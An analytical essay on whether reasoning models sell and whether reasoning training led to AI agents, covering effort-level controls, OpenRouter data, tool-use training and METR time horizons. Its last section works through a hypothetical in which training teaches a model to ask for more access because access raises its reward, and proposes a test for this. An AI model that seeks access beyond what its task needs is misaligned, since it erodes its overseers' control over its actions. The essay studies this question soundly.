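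Journalists suggested less flattering reasons. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argued that OpenAI was counting on many free users never to check which model they had. Simple arithmetic shows the attraction. If a reasoned answer costs ten times as much as a quick one, and the router sends one question in ten to the reasoning model, the average cost is

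0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

times the cost of answering everything quickly. The figures are invented, but any router that often chose reasoning would have been expensive on a plan that brought in no subscription money.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* put more weight on users' impatience. Reasoning models could take several minutes, most users did not want to wait, and OpenAI had already added an "Answer now" button that cut the thinking short. Gizmodo also linked the router's withdrawal to the end of OpenAI's practice of sending sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, but that change had come earlier. OpenAI announced in October that an updated GPT-5 Instant handled such conversations equally well and would receive them instead.

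OpenAI's next steps support the explanation that users were impatient, because they affected people who had deliberately chosen to use reasoning. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had "observed users prefer faster responses", according to its *Model Release Notes*. It made another small cut to Standard on 3 February after further tests. Shorter thinking also saves OpenAI money on flat-rate subscriptions, so these changes don't separate the two explanations.

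The January change also accidentally shortened the Extended setting. OpenAI did not restore it until 4 February, so for 25 days people who asked for longer thinking got less of it than OpenAI intended. The provider controls how much thinking time each level gives, even when users choose the level.

A month before the withdrawal, OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.1 Instant with what it called light adaptive reasoning for tougher questions. If GPT-5.2 Instant kept this feature, free users lost automatic access to the stronger model but still had one that could reason briefly without being told to.

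### Effort levels in the current models

By late 2026, the leading companies had settled on a similar compromise for most of their models, in which the customer picks a rough level of effort and the model decides how much to think on each question.

Anthropic went furthest in giving the model control over thinking time. *Adaptive thinking*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, says that Anthropic discouraged token budgets with Claude Opus 4.6 and stopped accepting them with Opus 4.7. Anthropic replaced them with a mode in which the model decides, for each request, whether to think at all. Developers can still cap the combined length of the thinking and the answer, but Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the effort level as "soft guidance" that doesn't guarantee a particular number of tokens.

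The software writes the chosen level into the model's prompt, so the model receives it as part of its input, much like a written instruction. It does not cut the thinking off at a set point. In terms of the earlier formula, V p(n) − c n, a higher level tells the model to act as though V, the value of a right answer, were larger. Suppose that p(n) = 1 − e^(−n/k), where a larger k means a harder question. The best length is then

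n* = k ln( V / (k c) ).

If tokens cost $10 a million and a right answer is worth $1, n* is about 1,200 tokens for an easy question (k = 200) and 7,800 for a harder one (k = 2,000). If the customer values a right answer at only 10 cents, n* falls to about 800 and 3,200. An ideal model would therefore adjust to both the customer's priorities and the question's difficulty, and the customer would have to specify only the priorities. Anthropic does not disclose how it trains its models to respond to effort levels, so we do not know how close they come to this ideal.

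The settings in late 2026 were as follows.

| Product | Levels the customer can choose | Default |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Free and Go (GPT-5.6 Luna) | Quick answer, or a Think button | Quick answer |
| ChatGPT, paid plans with GPT-6 | Instant, Medium, High, and on some plans Extra High and Pro | The user's selection |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Low, medium, high, xhigh, max | High |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low, medium, high, xhigh, max | Medium |
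| Claude Haiku 5.5 | The same five, or thinking off | Medium |
| Gemini 4 | Low, medium, high | Medium |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Minimal, low, medium, high | Minimal |

Anthropic's *Effort* explains that developers cannot turn thinking off on Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI's API accepts a setting of "none" that, according to Docker, disables reasoning. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the amount of thinking as dynamic by default and the level setting as a way to influence it. All three companies left the model some discretion, but they disagreed about whether customers should be able to remove it.

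OpenAI returned control of ChatGPT's thinking time to users in stages. In March 2026 it moved automatic switching for paid users into a configuration menu. In August it introduced a slider for paid users, described in OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), and the Think button for free users. On the Plus and Pro plans, one model now gave both quick and slow answers, so changing the thinking level no longer meant switching models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the Business plan still has an option that adds thinking automatically when the user has chosen Instant, but the Plus and Pro website does not. Higher levels take longer and use up a subscriber's allowance faster, as Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) explained, though the monthly fee stays the same.

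A company's pricing gives it a reason to prefer one kind of control over another. API customers pay for thinking tokens, including those they never see. In Anthropic's example of a usage record, 312 of the 348 output tokens are thinking. Longer thinking therefore earns a seller more from API customers, but on a flat subscription it only adds to the seller's costs. This could help explain why OpenAI shortened thinking in ChatGPT while Anthropic removed the off switch from some API models. But Anthropic also lowered the default level on Opus 5.5 from high to medium, which reduces what it earns from a typical request, and it advises developers to test whether higher levels help before paying for them. It says the maximum level on Fable 5.2 often brings only a small gain over the one below.

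If buyers had paid for reasoning but insisted on setting its length themselves, that would have counted against the market claim. The evidence from these controls is mixed. The newest Claude and Gemini models no longer offer exact token budgets, which might mean that few developers missed them. But the companies removed the option, so developers who bought Opus 4.7 did not choose adaptive thinking over a budget. Rough levels are still available everywhere, which suggests that customers want some say in how much a model thinks.

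### What half of all tokens means

The best public evidence on what developers buy comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models from different companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025) examined more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that reasoning models' share grew from negligible in early 2025 to more than half by the end of November. OpenRouter's customers pick a model for each request, so they had alternatives. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but the trend is too large to depend on their interpretation.

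The measure counts every token that goes into or comes out of a reasoning model, whether or not the model reasons. The average request had grown to about 6,000 tokens of input and 400 of output, so roughly 94 per cent of the traffic was text that customers sent. Long prompts therefore weigh heavily. If requests to reasoning models were on average four times as long as other requests, and made up a share s of all requests, they would account for half of the tokens when

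4s = 1 − s,

that is, when s is only one in five.

The output figure also suggests that much of this traffic involved little thinking. Average output, including any hidden reasoning, rose from about 150 tokens in early 2024 to 400. Even if one request in five accounted for the whole increase, those requests would have gained only about 1,250 tokens each, while R1 averaged nearly 8,800 on competition problems. Several of the models that Aubakirova and colleagues class as reasoning models also let customers turn thinking off or keep it very short.

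Programming's share of tokens grew over the same period, from about 11 per cent to more than half. Aubakirova and colleagues date the lower figure to early 2025, but their categories go back only to May, so the starting point is uncertain. Programming requests often contain more than 20,000 tokens of input. A developer who started sending whole files of code to a new reasoning model would have raised the shares of both programming and reasoning models, and might have chosen the model for the code it wrote without caring how its thinking time was controlled.

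Grok Code Fast 1, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the most reasoning traffic of any model in late 2025, even after the researchers excluded its free launch period. They attribute its rise to aggressive distribution, competitive prices and developers' interest in its focus on code. Supply also mattered, because the leading new models of that year, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, could all reason. A customer who wanted the best model available would usually have bought a reasoning model.

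OpenRouter's figures show that many developers who were free to choose moved to reasoning models within a year. The figures do not cover the large businesses that buy directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They do not conflict with Altman's much lower percentages for ChatGPT, because OpenRouter counts tokens, mostly from developers, while Altman's percentages count people.

### Preferences when the task varies

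When OpenAI launched o1-preview, it asked people to compare the model's answers with GPT-4o's on difficult, open-ended requests, without telling them which model had written which answer. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some natural language tasks, which include writing. OpenAI concluded that the model did not suit every use.

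The split fits Epoch AI's suspicion that reasoning training helps most where a program can check the answer. But the two models differed in more than the amount of reasoning, so the split doesn't necessarily mean that longer thinking is useless for prose. A later comparison was cleaner, because OpenAI's o3-pro, released in June 2025, used the same underlying model as o3 but thought for longer. Expert reviewers preferred its answers to o3's in every category OpenAI tested, including help with writing.

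That result supports the value of extra computation more than the value of self-direction, because OpenAI built o3-pro to think longer whether or not the model would have chosen to. The reviewers were also judging the quality of the answers, while subscribers have to wait for them as well. OpenAI recommended o3-pro only where reliability was worth a wait of a few minutes. The people who preferred faster responses in January 2026 were judging both the answer and the wait, as buyers do.

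Models that think little or not at all still have a large market. In May 2025, eight months after o1-preview, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT "by popular demand", because developers liked it. GPT-4.1 does not write a long chain of thought, and OpenAI offered it as an alternative to o3 and o4-mini for simpler, everyday programming. Anthropic sells Haiku 5.5 for sorting, extracting and routing large amounts of text quickly. Google sets Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to think as little as possible unless a developer asks for more.

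ChatGPT is the largest case, with an audience that OpenAI put at a billion people a week in August 2026. Users on the free plan get a quick answer unless they press a button. OpenAI has not said how many press it, so this default is better evidence of what is profitable to offer free users than of what they would choose.

Roleplay may be another such market. Aubakirova and colleagues found that more than half of the tokens sent to open-weight models, which anyone can download, went on roleplay and similar creative dialogue. These models handled about a third of OpenRouter's traffic, so roughly a sixth of all its tokens went on this use. A reply in roleplay can hardly be incorrect, though it can be dull, and a long pause spoils the game. The researchers do not say how much of this traffic went to reasoning models, so roleplay is only a plausible example.

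Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small, fast model, thinks by default, though developers can turn this off. Competition has made the ability to think longer a standard feature, even in models that people buy for speed. On the strongest reading of Gwern's market claim, competition should also have driven quick answers out of the market, but it has not.

### What revenue can and cannot show

The companies that sell these models have grown quickly. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year before. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, and OpenAI had an adjusted operating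 loss of $10.9 billion.

These revenue figures make it hard to argue that buyers rejected reasoning models, but they are weak evidence of whether buyers wanted models that decide how long to think. Both companies sold such models, yet Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold and OpenAI's threefold, so something else must account for most of the difference.

OpenAI's figures for its coding agent, Codex, don't show how much of the product's growth came from the model's control over its reasoning. The Next Web (2026) reported that the number of people using Codex each week rose from 5 million at the end of May to roughly 8 million by the middle of July. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 during that time, and use of its agent products grew about 2.5 times in the following week. It also launched ChatGPT Work, a product for office tasks, on 9 July, and Altman repeatedly reset people's usage limits to encourage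 use. Even if OpenAI's figures are exact, they don't separate the effects of the better model, the new product and the looser limits.

Prices and distribution changed too. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year, which would have attracted customers even if the models had worked as before. OpenAI expanded Go from 18 countries to 98 between 8 and 30 October 2025. Six weeks later it made quick answers the default on that plan, so any revenue from the expansion came largely from a product in which people have to ask for longer reasoning. The companies also kept improving their base models.

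The losses raise a further doubt, because the market claim is about what people will buy at full price. If investors cover part of the cost of long reasoning, buyers may be using more of it than they would pay for themselves. An operating loss does not prove this, because it includes spending on research and on training future models, so a company can profit on each answer and still lose money overall. Anthropic blamed its loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Settling the question would require each company's costs and revenue for each level of effort, which neither has published.

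### Data that would isolate self-direction

A company could test the second part of the market claim by assigning subscribers at random to three versions of one model. The first version would answer without a chain of thought. The second would think for the same number of tokens on every question, after training at that length. The third would decide for itself, with the same average number of tokens as the second. All three would have the same price, name and usage limits. If Y is the share of subscribers who renew, then

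value of reasoning at a fixed length = Y₂ − Y₁,

value of self-direction = Y₃ − Y₂.

Suppose that 80 per cent renew with the first version, 86 with the second and 88 with the third. Reasoning as a whole would then have added 8 points, including 2 from self-direction. Revenue figures reflect only roughly the total effect, mixed with the effects of everything else that changed. With about 4,500 people in each group, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a 2-point difference. OpenAI already uses continuing experiments with users to adjust its default thinking times. The self-directed version would answer easy questions sooner. The company should measure this difference in waiting time but not adjust the results to remove it, because faster answers to easy questions are one of the benefits of matching effort to difficulty.

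Some of the useful data probably already exist. Google could count how many Gemini 2.5 developers used an automatic thinking budget and how many set their own, excluding those who never changed the setting, because accepting a default is weak evidence of a preference. Anthropic could do the same for Opus 4.6, which accepted both token budgets and adaptive thinking. The best evidence would come from customers who tried both options on the same work and then kept one.

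The withdrawal of the router could serve as a natural experiment. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the same day, so comparing free users before and after would mix the effects of the two changes. Plus subscribers, however, received the new model and kept automatic switching. If F is the average number of days a week that free users return, and P is the same figure for Plus subscribers, the effect of losing the router is roughly

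(F_after − F_before) − (P_after − P_before),

provided that the new model affected both groups equally. OpenAI could also count how many free users who had often received reasoned answers from the router went on to select Thinking for themselves. A large number would mean that people had come to value reasoning once they had experienced it. If hardly any did, the rise from 1 to 7 per cent that Altman announced in August 2025 was mostly the router's doing.

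## Did control over reasoning lead to control over actions?

OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT Work do more than reason and reply. Codex edits files and runs programs, which o1-preview could not do in ChatGPT. When Codex does this without asking, it is an agent by Karnofsky's definition. The expansion claim depends on whether such agents grew out of reasoning models and, if so, why.

### Training with tools

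Developers give a model tools by teaching it to write requests, such as search queries or commands, in a fixed format. Software outside the model detects each request, pauses the writing, carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. In the notation used for R1-Zero, the state now includes the tools' results as well as the question and the model's own words. The action is still the choice of the next token, and a search or a file edit is a short sequence of tokens.

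The objective needs one change. The model did not choose the words on a web page, so training should not make them more or less probable. If M is the set of positions at which the model wrote the token itself, an attempt with advantage A contributes

A × Σ_{t in M} log π_θ(o_t | q, o_1, …, o_{t−1}).

The sum skips the tools' tokens, although they still affect the model's later choices because they are part of the text it reads.

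Suppose the task is to repair a program that reports each customer's average order and crashes when a customer has no orders. The project has 12 tests, and two of them fail. One attempt might go like this:

1. The model reasons that the program is probably dividing by zero, and runs the tests to see which ones fail.
2. It opens the file and finds the division.
3. It edits the line so that the average is 0 when there are no orders.
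4. It runs the tests again. Eleven pass, but the last one expects a blank in the monthly report where the program now prints 0.
5. It reads that test, corrects the report, runs the tests a third time, sees them all pass and finishes.

A program then runs the tests once more and gives a reward of 1 if all 12 pass. Suppose that in two of a group of four attempts, the model reran the tests after its first edit and succeeded, while in the other two it stopped after that edit and failed. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training therefore makes the model more likely to rerun the tests after an edit and less likely to stop there. The same arithmetic made "wait" more common in R1-Zero.

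Tools also give the model information it cannot get by thinking longer. Reasoning about division would not have revealed that the report needed a blank. But actions have lasting effects, so a bad edit stays in the file until the model reverses it. Training with tools is also slower, because each attempt needs its own copy of the project and has to wait for the tests to run.

### From o1 to coding agents

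In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report. OpenAI built it on a version of o3 and trained it end to end by reinforcement learning on hard browsing tasks, so the reward for the finished result trained all the searches and reasoning, and no engineer scripted their order. Gwern's essay had made a similar forecast for image recognition, that networks able to search Google Images for the most informative picture would beat those that could not.

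OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could call tools in the middle of its chain of thought. It might search for a figure, use it in a Python calculation, and search again if the result looked wrong. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach it when to use a tool as well as how. The first version of Codex, released a month later, ran on a model that OpenAI had made by training o3 further on programming tasks.

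Other companies took a similar approach. In September 2025, xAI described Grok 4 Fast as "trained end-to-end with tool-use reinforcement learning" (quoted in Willison, 2025). DeepSeek published its V3.1 model with sample prompts for a coding agent, a Python agent and a search agent, which Willison took as more evidence that the leading laboratories had settled on those three uses. In December, DeepSeek presented V3.2 as its first model to combine thinking with tool use, after training it on about 85,000 instructions in more than 1,800 artificial environments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September 2026 the company's researchers were using coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and these agents could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

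OpenAI trained o1 to control its reasoning, then used the same method to train o3 and its successors to control tools. If its agents had come from a separate line of work, that would have counted against the expansion claim.

Language models could act without reasoning training. Hobbyists connected GPT-3 to a command line in 2020, and in October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the mouse. Those systems mostly managed short tasks, so reasoning training may have mattered because it made long ones feasible.

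### Reasoning and long tasks

One reason to expect control over reasoning to lead to control over actions is that recovering from mistakes matters more as tasks get longer. If mistakes that would ruin a task are rare and equally likely at every step, a model that learns to catch and fix half of them can manage tasks about twice as long.

The direct comparisons are mixed. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates how long a person would need for the WeirdML problems that each model can solve, and every model goes through the same procedure. The estimate is 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 6.2 hours for o1-preview, from that September. The confidence intervals don't overlap. This is a 3.3-fold increase in three months, compared with about 1.5-fold at the overall rate of one doubling every 4.8 months. OpenAI had not trained o1-preview as a tool-using agent, so this is decent evidence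 that reasoning training helps with longer work. However, the two models came from different companies and may have differed in many other ways.

METR's original estimates reverse the order found on WeirdML. They give o1-preview a time horizon of about 22 minutes and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no comparable reasoning training, about 28 minutes. The order may have changed because METR's tasks, unlike WeirdML's, require many actions with tools.

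In mid-2025, Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, compared several models on 52 programming tasks in the same agent framework, Claude Code. GLM-4.5, which can reason at length, won 80.8 per cent of its comparisons with Qwen3-Coder but only 53.9 per cent of those with Kimi K2. Neither of the other two models writes a long chain of thought. Kimi K2's developers had trained it heavily on tool use, which seems to have made up for most of what it lacked in reasoning.

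Long deliberation may not be what makes a reasoning model useful as an agent. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it published whichever score was higher, with or without extended thinking. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, it published the scores without extended thinking. An agent that can run the software's tests has less need to check its work by thought alone. But both models had been through reasoning training, so these scores don't show that the training was unnecessary.

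### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon gives the longest record of progress on tasks that require actions. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then runs each model inside software that supplies tools, and fits a curve relating success to the human time. The curve can be written as

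P(success) = 1 / (1 + (h/H)^b),

where h is the time a person needs, H is the 50 per cent horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H measures difficulty. It is not the time for which an agent can run alone, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) collects the first three, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports those for Claude. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the last, citing The Information.

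| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week |

The later figures are less precise. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR then had few tasks long enough to test it. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks.

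The trend is more reliable than any single point. In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days over the whole record and every 131 days since 2023. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in human completion times changed the doubling times by less than 10 per cent, but that a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. An early-2026 forecast, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November, when Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months.

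A statistical correction makes the growth since reasoning models arrived look more impressive. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Ordinary models made most of their progress in the easy range, and reasoning models made theirs beyond it.

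However, no sudden leap can be credited to reasoning. Greenblatt had thought that a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning might bring an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50 per cent faster than before, with no very large jumps.

GPT-5's results also suggest that long tasks require more than catching mistakes. If its risk of failure were the same at every step, its 80 per cent horizon would be 44 minutes, which is 32 per cent (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) of its 50 per cent horizon. METR measured 25 minutes. On tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures therefore came from tasks it could not do however often it tried,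 which better checking would not have fixed.

Reasoning training probably helped make long tasks feasible, but the record doesn't show how much, because the models with the longest horizons also had better base models and the most training with tools.

### Why did agents follow reasoning models?

The explanation most favourable to Gwern is that control over reasoning is a skill that carries over to actions. On this view, a model that learns when to recheck a proof also learns something about when to rerun a test. If so, a model trained only on mathematics should act better as soon as someone connects it to tools, and the benefit should extend to fields where no program can check the result.

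o1-preview's result on WeirdML is the best example of such carry-over. But if the skill carried over completely, DeepSeek would not have needed 1,800 environments to teach V3.2 to use tools, and Kimi K2 should have fallen much further behind GLM-4.5. To measure the effect properly, researchers would train one copy of a base model on mathematics alone, leave another copy untrained, and give both the same tools and tasks. Both copies would need the same basic instruction in formatting tool requests, so that the untrained one did not fail just because its requests were badly formatted.

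Another explanation is that the laboratories wanted agents all along, and reasoning was a means to that end. If so, they would have tried to build agents before reasoning models existed, and they did. OpenAI released Universe, a platform for training AI systems to use games and websites, in 2016, and in 2021 it trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Sam Altman's forecast, from January 2025, that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. xAI announced its Grok 3 model as the start of "The Age of Reasoning Agents". There was also a non-commercial motive. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a forum post from 2024, predicted that people would make agents anyway "because ML researchers love making things".

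The laboratories' intentions explain why they connected reasoning models to tools so quickly, but not why agents began to work well when they did. OpenAI had wanted software that could use a website for about eight years before it had any that worked well. The laboratories' intentions also don't explain which fields agents are good at. Companies would pay a lot for an agent that could manage a project or choose a research direction, so if intentions were the explanation, the laboratories should have put effort into those fields too.

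A common cause could explain both the timing and the fields. Mathematics problems with known answers and programs with tests both let developers compute rewards easily and automatically. Once developers had a method for training on such rewards and base models good enough to earn some, they could train reasoning and action in quick succession, whether or not either skill helped the other. If so, agents should be strong where a program can check the work and weak where it can't, even if demand is high in both.

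METR's latest results fit that prediction well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

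The companies' internal figures show a similar gap. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. On METR's tasks, the best models had about the same success rate with work ten to twenty times as long. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of task that models can complete 80 per cent of the time. For September, Naam's extrapolation from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own research work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The true gap could be much smaller, because Naam reconstructed the benchmark figure from a capability index and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

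Real work also differs from benchmarks in that it depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Even within programming, the ability to check results does not fully explain how well agents perform, because some checkable tasks are simply hard. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75 per cent of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a trained model, even though a program can usually test whether such code works.

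The carry-over explanation could also account for weak results in fields that are hard to check, if models had learned from mathematics only the kind of control that suits problems with definite answers. It would then predict nearly the same pattern as a shared source of reward. The shared reward fits the evidence better because developers needed so much separate training with tools, and a model with little reasoning but plenty of that training did almost as well. I think the shared reward explains most of the sequence, and the laboratories' intentions explain why they paid for the environments. Carry-over probably contributed too, but less.

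### Whether agents "want more agency"

People granted the models every permission described here. OpenAI decided that o3 could search the web. An OpenAI researcher told Willison that, at an international programming contest in September 2025, the company let its models compile and test their code but gave them no internet access. OpenAI says that people there still choose the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

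The same division appears in the mathematics of training. Reinforcement learning changes how likely the model is to take each action the developers have made available, but it doesn't add new actions. In the coding example, the model learned to run the tests more often, which it could do only because someone had supplied the command. Gwern expects the set of available actions to grow because an algorithm can do more when it controls more of its surroundings. That gives the owner a motive to add permissions, so on this reading the line about agency, like the essay's title, describes a commercial incentive.

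Armstrong's argument in *Tools want to become agents* doesn't depend on a market. A capable system might recommend wider access for itself as part of the best plan, but a person would still have to agree.

Training could also produce something closer to the prediction's literal meaning. Suppose a model can ask for access to a database, asks in 10 per cent of its attempts, and always receives access when it asks. It succeeds in 80 per cent of the attempts with access and 40 per cent of those without. The average reward is 0.44 and the standard deviation is about 0.50, so attempts that include a request have an average advantage of about +0.73 and the others about −0.08. Training would make requests more common, and the model would have learned to seek more agency because agency increased its reward.

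The model might still be asking for access to the database only because it rightly judges that the database is useful. Researchers could test this by offering access that is irrelevant to the task and comparing how often the model asks for it before and after training. They can't learn this from time horizons, which measure how well models use the access they already have.
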